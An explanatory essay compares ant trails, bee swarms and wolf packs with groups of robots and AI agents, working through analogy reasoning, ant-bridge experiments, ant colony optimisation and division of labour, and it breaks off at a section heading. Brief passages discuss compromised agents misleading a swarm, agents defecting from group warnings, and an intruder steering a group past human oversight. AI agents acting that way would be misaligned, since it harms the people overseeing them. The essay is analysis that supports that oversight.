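# Ants, bees and wolf packs as models for groups of robots and AI agents

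## What the comparison between animal groups and machines claims

Animals in ant colonies, honeybee swarms and wolf packs coordinate their behaviour, and engineers have used all three as models for groups of robots and computer programs. Commentators also use them to predict how large numbers of machines will act together and whether people will be able to stop them. Copying a design and making a prediction require different things of the comparison.

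An ant that finds food lays a trail of scent, called pheromone, on its way back to the nest, and other ants follow it. *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* (Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié, 2012) describes how ants choose a route when the way to the food crosses a bridge with two identical branches. The first ants choose at random, and one branch happens to get slightly more scent. Later ants favour that branch and add their own scent, so most of the traffic ends up there.

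After leaving its old nest, a honeybee swarm hangs in a cluster, usually from a tree branch, while scouts look for a cavity to live in. A returning scout performs a waggle dance, which tells other bees where the site is. *The neglected bee trees* recounts that some of the bees that attend the dance fly out, inspect the site and may join in the dancing. Every dancer stops after a while, however good its site, so a site remains under consideration only if new bees keep dancing for it. After hours or days the bees agree on a site and the swarm flies off.

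Wolves that hunt elk set a herd running, chase it, and close in when one animal falls behind. Biologists disagree about how much planning or leadership this requires. A wolf pack is small and stable, and its members, usually two parents and their offspring, know one another.

The fourth case is *Agent Swarm*, a software product from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is built from language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions and uses tools, such as web search, to pursue a task. When a user asked for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, one program, the orchestrator, split up the job, started 300 sub-agents to search in parallel, and collected their findings in tables.

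Ants and bees have no equivalent of the orchestrator. In the strict sense, a swarm is a large group whose members act on local information and produce an ordered result with no member directing the whole. Agent Swarm does not meet this definition because it has a central controller, a member that holds an overall plan and tells the others what to do. Researchers have long used the term loosely. Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced "swarm intelligence" in 1989 for simulated groups of simple robots that organise themselves (Martinoli, in *Collective Complexity out of Individual Simplicity*, also credits Suzanne Hackwood). Şahin (2005), in *Swarm robotics*, reports that Beni meant it as a "buzz word", which researchers on social insects and on optimisation then took up. Eric Bonabeau, Marco Dorigo and Guy Theraulaz later extended it to any algorithm or problem-solving device inspired by insect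 colonies or other animal societies.

### Individual rules and group results

A driver in rush-hour traffic brakes when the car ahead gets too close. This is an individual rule, meaning what one member of a group does in response to what it senses. A jam forms behind, though no driver wants one. The jam is a group result, a pattern that appears when many members follow their rules at once. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* (Sumpter, Mann and Perna, 2012) uses traffic to show that a group result can depend little on some details about the individuals. Congestion depends strongly on how densely cars fill the road, and weakly if at all on where the drivers come from or are going.

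In positive feedback, a choice becomes more likely because others have already made it. People who cut across a lawn flatten the grass, and the flattened strip attracts more walkers until a path forms. Biologists call coordination through such traces stigmergy. The ants' bridge works in the same way, and so does a honeybee attack. When experimenters disturbed a hive and offered two identical lures at its entrance, most bees went for one of them, because the barbed stings left in a target give off an alarm scent that draws more bees. Something usually limits the process. For instance, a food source gets crowded or runs out, or the colony has no more foragers to send.

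When an experimenter repeatedly offers a group two identical options, positive feedback usually leads nearly all the animals to the left in some runs and nearly all to the right in others. Jeanson and colleagues collected examples of this pattern from ants panicking in an arena with two exits, cockroaches choosing a shelter and caterpillars choosing food. One can predict with some confidence that the group will pick a side, but which side it picks depends on small accidents at the start.

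### What "no central control" can mean

"Decentralized" can mean at least three things: that no member gives orders, that no member has information about the whole group, or that no member has more influence than another. Writers often shift between these meanings. Mastej (2025), in *Swarm Intelligence*, explains the term as having no access to global knowledge, which describes what members know but not whether one of them is in charge.

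Ants on a trail have all three properties. Research has found no ant that commands the others, although the naturalist Réaumur had earlier imagined a queen who did. Each ant has partial information. When scouts advertise several food sources at once, a scout has no more influence on the final choice than any other worker, even though it started the process.

Bee colonies fit some of these properties better than others. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most bees in a colony never visit any of the candidate homes, and most of those that do visit see only one. So knowledge is scattered, and no bee gives orders. Even without a commander, it is less clear that all bees have equal influence. Jeanson and colleagues note that scouts that already knew of possible nest sites before the move began can have a disproportionate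 effect on the outcome.

Moonshot AI likens the orchestrator in Agent Swarm to a coach who sees the big picture. The orchestrator directs all the sub-agents, but it receives only part of what they find, because each one keeps its own notes and passes on only its key conclusions.

Removing one member of a group does little damage if all members have roughly equal influence, however knowledge is distributed among them. When knowledge is scattered across the group, capturing and examining one member reveals little, even if the group has a commander. Showing that a group of machines has one of these properties does not show that it has the others.

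### How an argument by analogy works

Someone who argues by analogy starts from accepted similarities between two systems and concludes that the second also has some further feature of the first. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided the features into those known to be shared (the positive analogy), those known to differ (the negative analogy) and those not yet checked (the neutral analogy). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces these terms to John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and adopts Hesse's practice of comparing the two systems in a table. A short table for foraging ants and Agent Swarm follows.

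| Foraging ants | Agent Swarm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Many ants work at once | Up to 300 sub-agents work at once | Shared |
| Each ant has partial information | Each sub-agent keeps its own notes | Shared |
| No ant assigns tasks | The orchestrator assigns tasks | Different |
| Foraging survives the loss of any one ant | The task survives the loss of any one agent? | Not yet checked |

Any prediction about the machines belongs in the last row, because it concerns a feature no one has checked yet. If someone had already checked the feature, the comparison would only describe it. Hesse valued unchecked features for this reason. The memoir *Mary Brenda Hesse* notes that she stressed their heuristic role, which is to suggest where to look next.

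Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning is a model argument by analogy. In 1749 he listed twelve respects in which lightning agreed with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory fluid. He did not know whether it also attracted lightning, and he ended with "Let the experiment be made." A few decades later, Thomas Reid listed what the other planets share with the Earth (they orbit the sun, they turn on an axis, several have moons) and thought it not unreasonable that they too had living creatures. Both lists were respectable, so counting similarities does not separate Franklin's good argument from Reid's bad one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet formulated an acceptable rule for valid inferences by analogy.

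Hesse proposed judging an analogy by conditions rather than by counting similarities. The two things compared must have observable similarities, the shared features must be causally connected with the predicted one, and the features that cause it must not be among the known differences. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid with great success. But a fluid is conserved, and when they learned that heat is not, the analogy became unacceptable on Hesse's view.

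In the table, foraging survives the loss of any one ant because no ant assigns the tasks and because the scent stays on the ground after the ant that left it is gone. Agent Swarm lacks the first cause, since its orchestrator assigns the tasks. Both groups are large and spread their information around, but these similarities don't make up for that difference. The prediction may well hold for the loss of a sub-agent, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for the loss of the orchestrator.

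A known weakness of the causal condition is that Franklin would have failed it, because he knew of no causal link between his twelve similarities and the attraction to points. The condition is therefore too strict as a test of which ideas deserve an experiment. It seems about right for predictions that people mean to act on before any experiment, such as many forecasts about AI agents. An engineer who copies a rule from ants is in an easier position, because a working robot shows that the rule was worth copying even if biologists later revise their account of the ants.

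### One colony, three readings

The features of an ant colony that go into the comparison depend on how one understands the colony. It can be seen as a market, in which a strong pheromone trail works like a high price, drawing workers to a rich food source, and a weak trail loses them. Someone who sees a colony this way will expect to steer AI agents by changing the reward for each action, and will worry about rewarding the wrong behavior.

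In the early twentieth century, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler saw the insect colony as a single organism and coined the word "superorganism" for it. In this view, workers resemble cells. Applied to machines, it naturally suggests that the group has one purpose and that people should judge it as a whole. Researchers still use the idea. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* treats a bee colony's choice of nest as if one animal were perceiving a stimulus, and measures how the colony's response varies with the quality of the sites.

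The third reading treats the colony as many simple agents. In the early 1980s, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and Jacques Pasteels used simulations and mathematical models to show how workers that apply simple rules to local information can produce the colony's behavior. For machines, this suggests finding the rule each agent follows and changing either that rule or the agents' surroundings, without attributing goals to the group.

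Jeanson and colleagues think the idea of the superorganism did little to explain how individual behaviour becomes collective behaviour, and that modelling groups as simple agents has been extremely successful at explaining it. That is a good reason to prefer simple agents for questions about mechanism. It does not settle what to carry over to machines, because each comparison assumes something different about the members. Comparing a group to a market assumes that its members have their own interests, comparing it to a body assumes that they have almost none, and the simple-agent approach assumes that they are simple. Finding out which assumption fits three hundred copies of a language model requires studying language models.

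### Four claims about groups of machines

Most of what people conclude from the comparison comes down to four claims.

The first claim is that such groups need no leader. Ants and bees show that a group can do some tasks without one, but not that it does any task better that way. Moonshot AI took the opposite approach by training only the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and leaving the sub-agents unchanged.

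The second claim is that these groups have no head to cut off, a phrase Morris (2026) uses in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* to explain why swarms are hard to kill. This differs from the first claim because a group that could manage without a leader may still have one. A group of programs may also share things that ants do not, such as a data centre or an account with one supplier, and switching those off would stop all the programs at once. A group that is hard to destroy may also be easy to mislead, since Morris adds that a few compromised agents can lead a whole swarm "off a cliff".

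The third claim is that groups of simple members behave predictably. Sumpter and colleagues support it best, arguing that we can predict what a group will do without knowing the histories and motivations of its hundreds of members. They cite marching locusts, which switch from disordered to aligned movement as their number grows, as a simple model had predicted. But when they filmed glass prawns in a ring-shaped arena and found the same switch, several models with quite different rules could reproduce it. They had to check each model against the movements of individual prawns to learn that the animals were either reacting to others implausibly far away or, more likely, remembering earlier encounters. A model can therefore predict the group's behavior correctly while being wrong about its members, and the error may become apparent only when conditions change.

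Bariach and Law (2026) conflict with the third claim less than they seem to. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, they warn of populations of AI agents whose behaviour nobody can predict by aligning the agents one at a time, where aligning means training a model to act in accordance with human values. They deny that group behaviour can be predicted from the members individually, whereas Sumpter and colleagues predict it from density and interactions. It is less clear that AI agents are simple enough to form a swarm. *Human-inspired strategies for controlling swarm systems* defines a swarm partly by its simple agents and simple rules, and a program that can read, plan and write messages to its neighbours is a doubtful fit.

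The last claim is that members work for the common good. It follows from the picture of the colony as one body, but orderly movement is poor evidence for it. Sumpter and colleagues report that marching bands of locusts and crickets may form because each insect is trying to eat the one in front and get away from the one behind. For AI agents, Bariach and Law offer a parable in which a hundred fishing boats hear a warning that whales are near. Ninety turn back, and the ten that ignore the warning come home with the catch. Next time fewer may turn back. The story is invented and proves nothing about actual agents, but it shows that one would have to measure whether the group rewards members that defect.

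### Steering a group and overseeing it

A group of machines can be "controllable" in two senses. One is steerability, which means that an outside input can move the group to a chosen state. Control theory has a formal test for this. The other is oversight, which means that people can see what the group is doing, understand it, and correct or stop it in time.

With animal groups, a person can have one part of oversight without the other, either understanding what the group is doing or being able to change it. In August 2017 researchers set up three honeybee swarms around the Hainich forest in Germany and decoded the scouts' dances on the clusters. Because scouts report in public, a human observer can learn which sites the swarm is considering, and probably knows more about them than any single bee, but has no say in where the swarm goes. In an experiment with ants, researchers covered the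 two branches of a bridge with different papers. The ants preferred the branch with the lighter paper because the surface affected how well they could detect the scent. Someone who found the right paper by chance could redirect the colony's traffic without knowing why it worked.

Sumpter and colleagues note that manipulating just a fraction of the individuals can drastically change the behaviour of even a large group. This helps an engineer who wants to guide a thousand robots, but it would also let an intruder who controls a few of them guide the rest, leaving the engineer with very poor oversight of the group.

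## Ant trails and the search algorithms made from them

Ants that follow a pheromone trail add more pheromone to it, so a busy trail grows stronger. Pheromone also evaporates, so a trail that ants stop using fades. The ants don't need to meet each other or know how many have used the trail before them.

Ants are more likely to follow a stronger trail. *Trail Pheromone Does Not Modulate Subjective Reward Evaluation in Lasius niger Ants* reports a test in which black garden ants came to a fork with gland extract on one branch. At the weakest of three concentrations, 73 per cent took the marked branch. Doubling the concentration raised this to 85 per cent, and doubling it again raised it to 94. When the branch carried only the solvent, the ants split about evenly. So a few ants leave even a strong trail at a fork, which gives the colony some chance of finding something better.

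The word stigmergy comes from work on termites. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé watched termites begin a nest by dropping pellets of earth roughly at random. Once enough pellets lay in one spot, they prompted other termites to drop more there, and in this way the termites built pillars and arches. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999), in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, set two conditions for using the word: the information is a physical change in the surroundings, and only an animal that visits the place can get it. AI agents that leave messages in a shared store may not meet the second condition, because an agent can often read the whole store from anywhere.

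### The double-bridge experiments

The best-known evidence on trails comes from experiments with Argentine ants by Deneubourg's group in Brussels in the late 1980s. The researchers placed a bridge with two branches between a nest and a food source and counted how many ants chose each branch. *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) reports the version in which one branch is longer than the other.

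When the branches were the same length, the ants used both at first and then mostly one. Von Thienen (2016) reports in *A new approach in understanding pheromone based collective behavior of ants* that more than 80 per cent of the ants took one branch in 10 of 26 trials and the other branch in 13. In the remaining three trials, neither branch had more than 80 per cent of the ants.

When one branch was twice as long as the other, more than 80 per cent of the ants took the short one in 13 of 14 trials. The long branch never drew that large a share. The difference in travel time produced this result without any ant having to compare the two lengths. Suppose two ants leave the nest together and take different branches. The ant on the short branch reaches the food while the other is still halfway. When the first ant turns back, only the short branch has scent at the food end, so it probably goes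 home the way it came and marks the branch a second time. By then the other ant has just reached the food, where it too finds more scent on the short branch.

This explanation requires ants to mark in both directions. Argentine ants do, and they mark more heavily on the way home after finding food. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that black garden ants also reliably pick the shorter path, but that marking in both directions contributes much less to this than U-turns by ants that abandon a path partway along.

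### The choice function

Deneubourg's group put the decision at the fork into one formula:

P(left) = (h + L)^a / ((h + L)^a + (h + R)^a)

P(left) is the chance that the next ant goes left. L and R are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, measured in the model by the number of ants that have used each. The constant h sets how much pheromone it takes before the ants respond noticeably. The exponent a sets how strongly they favour the branch with more pheromone.

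If h = 20 and ten ants have gone left and none right, the chance that the next ant goes left is 30² / (30² + 20²) = 900/1300, or 0.69, with a = 2. With a = 1 it is 30/50, or 0.60. The eleventh ant is far from certain to follow the first ten because h weakens the effect of the early marks. The choice of exponent matters more as the number of ants grows.

| Ants so far (left, right) | Left's share so far | Chance the next goes left, a = 1 | Chance the next goes left, a = 2 |
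|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 60, 40 | 60% | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 300, 100 | 75% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 800, 200 | 80% | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The outcome depends on whether the next ant's chance of going left is higher or lower than the share of ants that have gone left so far. With a = 2, the chance is higher from the second row on, so the share keeps rising until nearly all the ants go left. With a = 1, the chance is always slightly lower, so the share drifts a little towards one half and then hardly moves, since each new ant is a smaller part of the total. Mathematicians call this case Pólya's urn. With a = 1, h = 20 and equal branches, about 95 per cent of colonies would end up with between 35 and 65 per cent of their ants on the left. Almost none would reach the 80 per cent that real colonies passed in 23 of 26 trials.

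The formula also gives the point at which a colony starts to favor one side. Let N be the number of ants that have crossed so far. Near an even split, each percentage point added to left's share raises the next ant's chance of going left by aN / (2h + N) points. The lead grows when that increase exceeds one point, which happens once N is larger than 2h / (a − 1). For h = 20 and a = 2, the threshold is 40 ants. For a = 1, the lead never grows because the increase is always less than one point.

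Deneubourg's group found that simulated colonies matched the real ones best when h was about 20 and a was about 2. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006) call the match very good in *Ant Colony Optimization*. But von Thienen points out that when one branch was twice as long as the other, more than 80 per cent of the ants took the short branch in only about 66 per cent of simulations, compared with 93 per cent of the real trials.

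### What a single ant does

The researchers fitted the exponent of 2 to counts of ants on branches and did not measure how an individual ant responds to a given amount of scent. So although the exponent seemed to mean that a branch with slightly more scent attracts each ant much more, they had not tested this directly.

Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, looked for the rule that individual ants follow when they form trails. They filmed twelve groups of 1,000 workers from above as each group explored an empty arena one metre across for an hour. Pheromone is invisible, so they estimated the amount at each point from the number of ants that had already passed over it. They compared these estimates with about 600,000 short segments of ant movement.

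The scent had no clear effect on the ants' speed, but it did affect their direction. The size of the turn was proportional to (L − R) / (L + R), where L and R are now the amounts of scent just ahead of the ant on its left and right. This is Weber's law, which also describes how people judge loudness or weight. The turn depends on the difference relative to the total, so an ant turns as far for 20 units against 10 as for 200 against 100. Evaporation shrinks both amounts in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the turn until the scent becomes too faint to smell.

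A proportional response corresponds to a = 1, and with a = 1 a colony would not settle on one branch. Perna and colleagues resolved this conflict by including the random turns ants make as they walk. An ant tends to turn towards the side with more scent, but its heading also varies at random, and at the fork it must take one branch or the other. Suppose the left has 60 per cent of the scent. At each step the ant then turns left by about 7 degrees on average, with random variation of about 35 degrees, so after one step it is heading left 58 per cent of the time. Over several steps the small average turn adds up while the random variation partly cancels, and after four steps the figure is about 66 per cent. The left branch therefore gets a larger share of the ants than it had of the scent, and its lead grows. The full calculation gives a steep S-shaped curve that fits the bridge data about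 as well as the original formula.

When simulated ants followed this rule on a bridge, about 70 per cent ended up on one branch. Real colonies showed a stronger preference, though the rule was based on ants in an open arena, and ants on a bridge also respond to its edges.

Von Thienen and his co-workers measured the choice at the fork directly by laying controlled amounts of gland extract on the two branches. For Argentine ants, they estimated an exponent of 1.06 instead of 2. In *Modeling shortest path selection of the ant Linepithema humile using psychophysical theory*, von Thienen, Metzler and Witte (2015) noted that the original parameters had been chosen to fit the same experiments the model was meant to explain. When they reran the simulations with measured values, the original formula no longer reproduced the results.

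A different formula, the psychometric function, worked. Psychologists use this curve to describe how reliably a person or animal notices a stimulus of a given strength, allowing for lapses. Von Thienen and his co-workers used one version for forks with scent on only one branch and another for forks with scent on both. Early in a trial, the ants often meet forks with scent on only one branch, and those early choices largely determine the outcome.

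Both groups found Weber's law, but they explain the colony's sharp choice differently, and both explanations could be partly right. Perna and colleagues attribute the sharp choice to the ant's unsteady walk up to the fork. Von Thienen and colleagues say it depends on how ants respond to the first marks.

For two decades, many researchers inferred from a steep group result that individual ants also had a steep response, but they did not. As with the glass prawns, more than one individual rule fitted the group pattern. The mistake matters to anyone who wants to change what a group does. In the account based on unsteady walking, ants that wandered more would spread themselves more evenly over the two branches. The original formula could not have predicted this because it has no term for wandering. Someone who watches only the output of a group of robots or programs can likewise infer the wrong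 rule for its members.

### Lock-in

Positive feedback helps a colony agree quickly, but it can also keep the colony on a bad choice. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) describes a version of the bridge experiment in which Argentine ants had only the long branch for the first 30 minutes. The researchers then added a branch half as long. Over 18 trials, the colonies kept using the longer branch.

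If 500 ants have used the long branch and none have used the new short one, the choice function with h = 20 and a = 2 predicts that fewer than two ants in a thousand will try the short branch. The rest will take the long branch and add to its scent. The colony could switch only if that scent faded, and in this species it lasts too long.

Colonies can also keep using a poor food source after a better one appears. Beckers and his colleagues reported in 1990 that black garden ants concentrated on the stronger of two sugar solutions when both were available from the start. But when a colony had built a trail to the weak solution before the strong one appeared, most of its foragers stayed with the weak one. The pavement ant, *Tetramorium caespitum*, switched to the stronger solution in the same kind of test. A pavement ant that finds food leads a group of nestmates to it, so its recruits can reach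 a new source even though the trail to the old one is stronger.

Pharaoh ants have a more elaborate set of signals, including a long-lasting attractive pheromone, a short-lived attractive one, and a short-lived repellent that acts as a "no entry" sign. Short-lived marks let the colony abandon a choice sooner, and the repellent lets ants close a branch before its attractive scent fades. In *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants*, I'Anson Price, Grüter and colleagues (2016) used 20 colonies of about 600 workers to test how firmly these ants settle on one of two feeders.

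When one feeder held sugar solution ten times as strong as the other, 12 colonies clearly favoured the better feeder, one favoured the worse, and seven favoured neither. With two identical feeders, seven colonies settled on one when both were weak, nine when both were of medium strength, and only four when both were strong. Earlier theory had predicted the opposite, because richer food brings more ants and more pheromone, which should strengthen the feedback. Weber's law may explain this, since a few extra marks on one branch make little relative difference when ants mark both heavily. The researchers checked for crowding at the feeders and found none.

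The Pharaoh ants had both feeders from the start, so the experiment shows when colonies avoid committing to one feeder but doesn't test whether they can abandon a choice once they have made it. It still suggests that lock-in is most likely where trails are weak and the first few marks have a large effect.

Crowding can also make a colony less committed to a single food source. Sumpter and colleagues describe colonies in which ants choose branches at random when few are leaving the nest. As traffic increases, the ants form a trail to one food source, and with more traffic still, they form a second trail because the first source has become crowded. Removing congestion from a group of robots might therefore also remove what makes some of them search elsewhere.

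### Army ants that walk in circles

Army ants can follow a trail until they die. In 1944 the American psychologist T. C. Schneirla, who spent years studying army ants in Panama, described a group of workers that had become separated from their colony and were walking in a circle, each following the ants ahead. They kept going until most of them were dead.

The workers are nearly blind and depend on scent and touch. If the head of a column meets its own trail, the trail becomes a closed loop, and every lap strengthens it through the same feedback that builds a useful trail. Schneirla's report describes a single event and gives no data on how often such circles form or break up.

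Perna and colleagues gave simulated ants only the turning rule they had measured in real ants. The simulated trails were more winding than real ones and formed more loops. The researchers concluded that the response to a single pheromone does not fully explain the trails, and that real ants probably also keep track of their own direction and position.

Ants of different species find their way by the sun, the forest canopy, remembered landmarks, or an estimate of the way home based on their steps and turns. In species that carry their food, an ant can also tell which way the nest lies because more of the ants heading towards it have loads. An army ant cut off from its colony has few such aids, and the ants circling with it are just as lost. A programmer who copies only the trail rule leaves out the other cues that keep most ants from getting trapped in a circle.

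### Ant colony optimisation

In the early 1990s Marco Dorigo and his colleagues turned the trail rule into a method for solving puzzles on a computer. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest tour that visits each city on a list once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities. Four cities have only three tours, but the number grows so fast that nobody can check every tour for a long list. Others later based search methods on other animals, such as the grey wolf optimiser, and some now use language models in place of the simulated ants.

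In ant colony optimisation, each link between two cities carries a number that stands for pheromone. The simplest version, Ant System, repeats three steps.

1. Each artificial ant builds a complete tour. From its current city it picks the next at random from those it has not yet visited, with a probability proportional to τ^α × (1/d)^β. Here τ is the pheromone on the link and d its length, while α and β set how much each of them counts.
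2. All pheromone fades. The program multiplies every number by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the evaporation rate.
3. Each ant adds Q/T to every link in its tour, where T is the length of the tour and Q a constant. Short tours therefore leave stronger marks.

In a small example of one round, cities A, B, C and D sit in order at the corners of a rectangle. AB and CD are 3 units long, BC and DA are 4, and the diagonals AC and BD are 5. Every link starts with 8 units of pheromone, and α = β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and Q = 112. An ant at A gives B a weight of 8/3, D a weight of 8/4 and C a weight of 8/5, so it goes to B with probability 0.43, to D with 0.32 and to C with 0.26.

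Suppose the first ant walks around the rectangle, A–B–C–D–A, a route of length 14. The second crosses both diagonals, A–B–D–C–A, a route of length 16. The first ant adds 112/14 = 8 units to each link it used, and the second adds 112/16 = 7 to each of its own.

| Links | At the start | After fading | Added by the ants | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB and CD | 8 | 4 | 8 + 7 | 19 |
| BC and DA | 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
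| AC and BD | 8 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The next ant to set out from A takes the diagonal with probability 0.19 instead of 0.26. If both ants then walk around the rectangle in the second round, the probability falls to 0.07. The program is settling on the shortest tour, although no artificial ant has compared tours.

The search could also have settled on a worse route. If both ants had happened to cross the diagonals in the first round, those links would have gained pheromone while BC and DA faded. The same lock-in occurred in the bridge experiments, and much of the later work on the method tries to prevent it.

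### What the designers changed

Ant System already differs from a real ant colony. An artificial ant keeps a list of the cities it has visited, which it needs to build a valid tour. Real ants do remember routes, and von Thienen found that memory changes how they respond to a trail, but there is no sign that they keep a complete record of where they have been. The artificial ant also knows the distance to every city it might visit next. Bonabeau and colleagues give typical settings of α = 1 and β = 5, which make distance a strong influence on the ant's choice. With β = 0, the ants follow pheromone alone, as real ants largely do, and the algorithm performs worse.

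The artificial ants mark a route only after finishing it, laying pheromone in proportion to the route's quality. A real ant lays pheromone as it walks, before it knows how long the trip will be. To copy the algorithm, it would have to measure the whole route and then walk it again, laying the right amount. Some ants do lay more pheromone when the food is rich, which they can do because they taste the food before starting back. Path length affects the trail through timing, because ants on a short path return sooner and pheromone builds up there earlier.

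Pheromone evaporates much faster in the program than on a real trail. With a typical ρ of 0.5, half the pheromone disappears every round. Bonabeau and colleagues write that programmers had to set evaporation higher than is biologically plausible to keep the search from getting stuck on mediocre tours. For Argentine ants, Perna and colleagues cite a half-life of about 30 minutes for a synthetic version of the trail pheromone and about four hours for extract from the ants' own glands. A trail may therefore hardly fade during an hour-long bridge experiment.

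Long-lasting trails may suit real ants. *Euprenolepis procera*, a rainforest ant that lives on mushrooms, abandons a trail when the mushrooms at its end are gone and returns to it when new ones grow there. A colony has to feed itself every day, and a dependable path to decent food can serve it better than a long search for the shortest path. A program searching for a tour can produce bad ones along the way, because only the best tour it finds matters.

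Later versions behave less like real ants. Dorigo and colleagues explain that in the MAX–MIN Ant System, only the ant with the best tour leaves pheromone, and every link's pheromone stays between a fixed minimum and maximum, so no link is ever ruled out or certain to be chosen. In Ant Colony System, each ant removes some pheromone from the links it uses during the round, which makes the ants behind it more likely to try other links. Real trail-laying ants add pheromone to the paths they use. Many versions also include a local search, which tries small changes to a finished tour, such as swapping two cities.

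In the versions where only the best ant leaves marks, a single routine compares all the ants' tours and picks the winner. This routine does not tell the ants where to go, so it is not quite a central controller, but no ant colony has anything like it. The strong performance of these versions is therefore poor evidence that a group without any central part can search well.

Bonabeau and colleagues report that the simplest version of the method does poorly on large travelling salesman problems, but that improved versions competed with the best general-purpose methods of 2000. They also called it the best method then available for one scheduling problem, in which some items must come before others. It was weak on problems generated uniformly at random. The algorithm works by finding pieces that many good solutions share, and in a random problem so many pieces look equally promising that the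 pheromone cannot separate them.

Ant colony optimisation shows that a rule taken from ants can be useful to engineers once they have changed it, but it shows less about the ants themselves. The early algorithms used a formula that Deneubourg's group had fitted to the bridge experiments, and they worked just as well after biologists found that individual ants follow a different rule.

### Robots that follow trails of light

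Researchers can use robots to test ideas about ants that observation alone cannot settle. On the trails of many ant species, an ant walking away from the nest meets forks where both branches bend off by about 30 degrees. On the way home, the branch towards the nest bends by about 30 degrees and the one leading away from it by about 120. Argentine ants mostly take the straighter branch, and biologists wondered whether they measure the angles.

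In *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations*, Garnier, Combe and colleagues (2013) tested the question with robots that could not measure angles. Each robot was a cube about two centimetres across. It wandered with small random turns, avoided obstacles, and steered towards light using two sensors that stood in for antennae. An overhead projector drew a slowly fading trail of blue light behind each robot. Ten robots at a time had an hour to travel between two areas joined by a maze of corridors, which offered seven possible routes from 86 to 178 centimetres long.

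Before there were any trails to follow, the robots took the straighter branch at 107 of 145 uneven forks, or 74 per cent. Ants in an earlier experiment took it 66 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A robot that tends to keep going forwards runs into the straighter branch more often. This shows that ants don't need to measure angles to favour the straighter branch, although they may still measure them.

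The researchers ran 15 trials in a maze with only even forks and 15 in a maze that also had uneven ones. In all 30, the robots ended up on the shortest route. They often began on another route and switched, sometimes several times, so they did not get stuck on one route the way the Argentine ants on the bridge had. In simulations, adding trails to the maze with even forks gave 1.3 times as many completed round trips. Changing the shape of the forks without adding trails gave only 1.05 times as many. In the maze with uneven forks, adding trails gave 1.8 times as many. Changing the corridors may therefore help robots considerably in finding short routes, even if their program stays the same.

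In these trials, no robot gave orders and no computer chose the route, but the robots relied on a laptop to lay their trails. A camera tracked a red light on each robot, and the laptop calculated where the trails should be and sent the image to the projector. The group could have lost a robot with little effect, but switching off the laptop would have erased every trail at once. Ant trails can't be erased this way because the scent is on the ground.

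## How ant colonies divide work without assigning it

A trail leads ants to food, but it doesn't determine how many of them forage while others feed the larvae or carry out the dead. No ant assigns these jobs. Biologists most often explain the division of work with the response-threshold model, in which each task gives off a stimulus and each worker has a threshold for responding to it. For example, hungry larvae signal for food, and a neglected corpse smells more strongly as time passes. A worker with a low threshold for corpses will start carrying one away while most of its nestmates still ignore it.

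Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, use a simple formula for the chance P that an idle worker takes up a task:

P = s^n / (s^n + t^n)

Here s is the strength of the stimulus, t is the worker's threshold, and n sets how steeply the worker's chance of responding rises as s passes t. When s equals t, the chance is one half. With n = 2, the value they use, the chance is 0.2 when s is half of t and 0.8 when s is twice t.

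The stimulus for a task rises at a steady rate and falls when a worker does the task. *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* (2026), which applies the same rule to human labour markets, notes that a neglected task therefore becomes more urgent until a worker attends to it.

### Two workers, then one

Suppose two workers feed the larvae. Worker A has a threshold of 10 and worker B a threshold of 30. Hunger rises by 6 units an hour, and an hour of feeding by one worker lowers it by 10. Each worker decides every hour whether to feed, with probability hunger²/(hunger² + threshold²). Hunger holds steady, on average, when their probabilities add up to 0.6. This happens at a hunger of 10, where A feeds with probability 100/200 = 0.5 and B with probability 100/1000 = 0.1. A therefore does five-sixths of the feeding without being assigned to it.

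Now take A away. At first B still feeds only one hour in ten, so hunger climbs, and B responds more as it does.

| Hours after A leaves | Average hunger | Chance that B feeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.40 |
| In the long run | 37 | 0.60 |

B ends up doing all the feeding that A and B did together before, but the larvae are now almost four times as hungry, which a count of feedings alone would not show. If hunger rose by more than 10 units an hour, B could not keep up even by feeding all the time. If A came back when hunger was at 37, it would feed with probability 0.93, hunger would fall, and B would go back to doing little.

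Theraulaz and colleagues also let thresholds change with practice, so that doing a task lowers a simulated worker's threshold for it and not doing it raises the threshold. Five identical workers with two tasks split into three specialists in one task and two in the other. The researchers then simulated a colony of 100 and removed the 50 specialists in one task. If the specialists were gone for more than about 1,700 time steps, other workers began to take over. After about 3,700 steps, the replacements tended to keep the job even when the old specialists returned. So a colony that learns may not return to its earlier division of work once a disturbance ends.

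### Removing workers from real colonies

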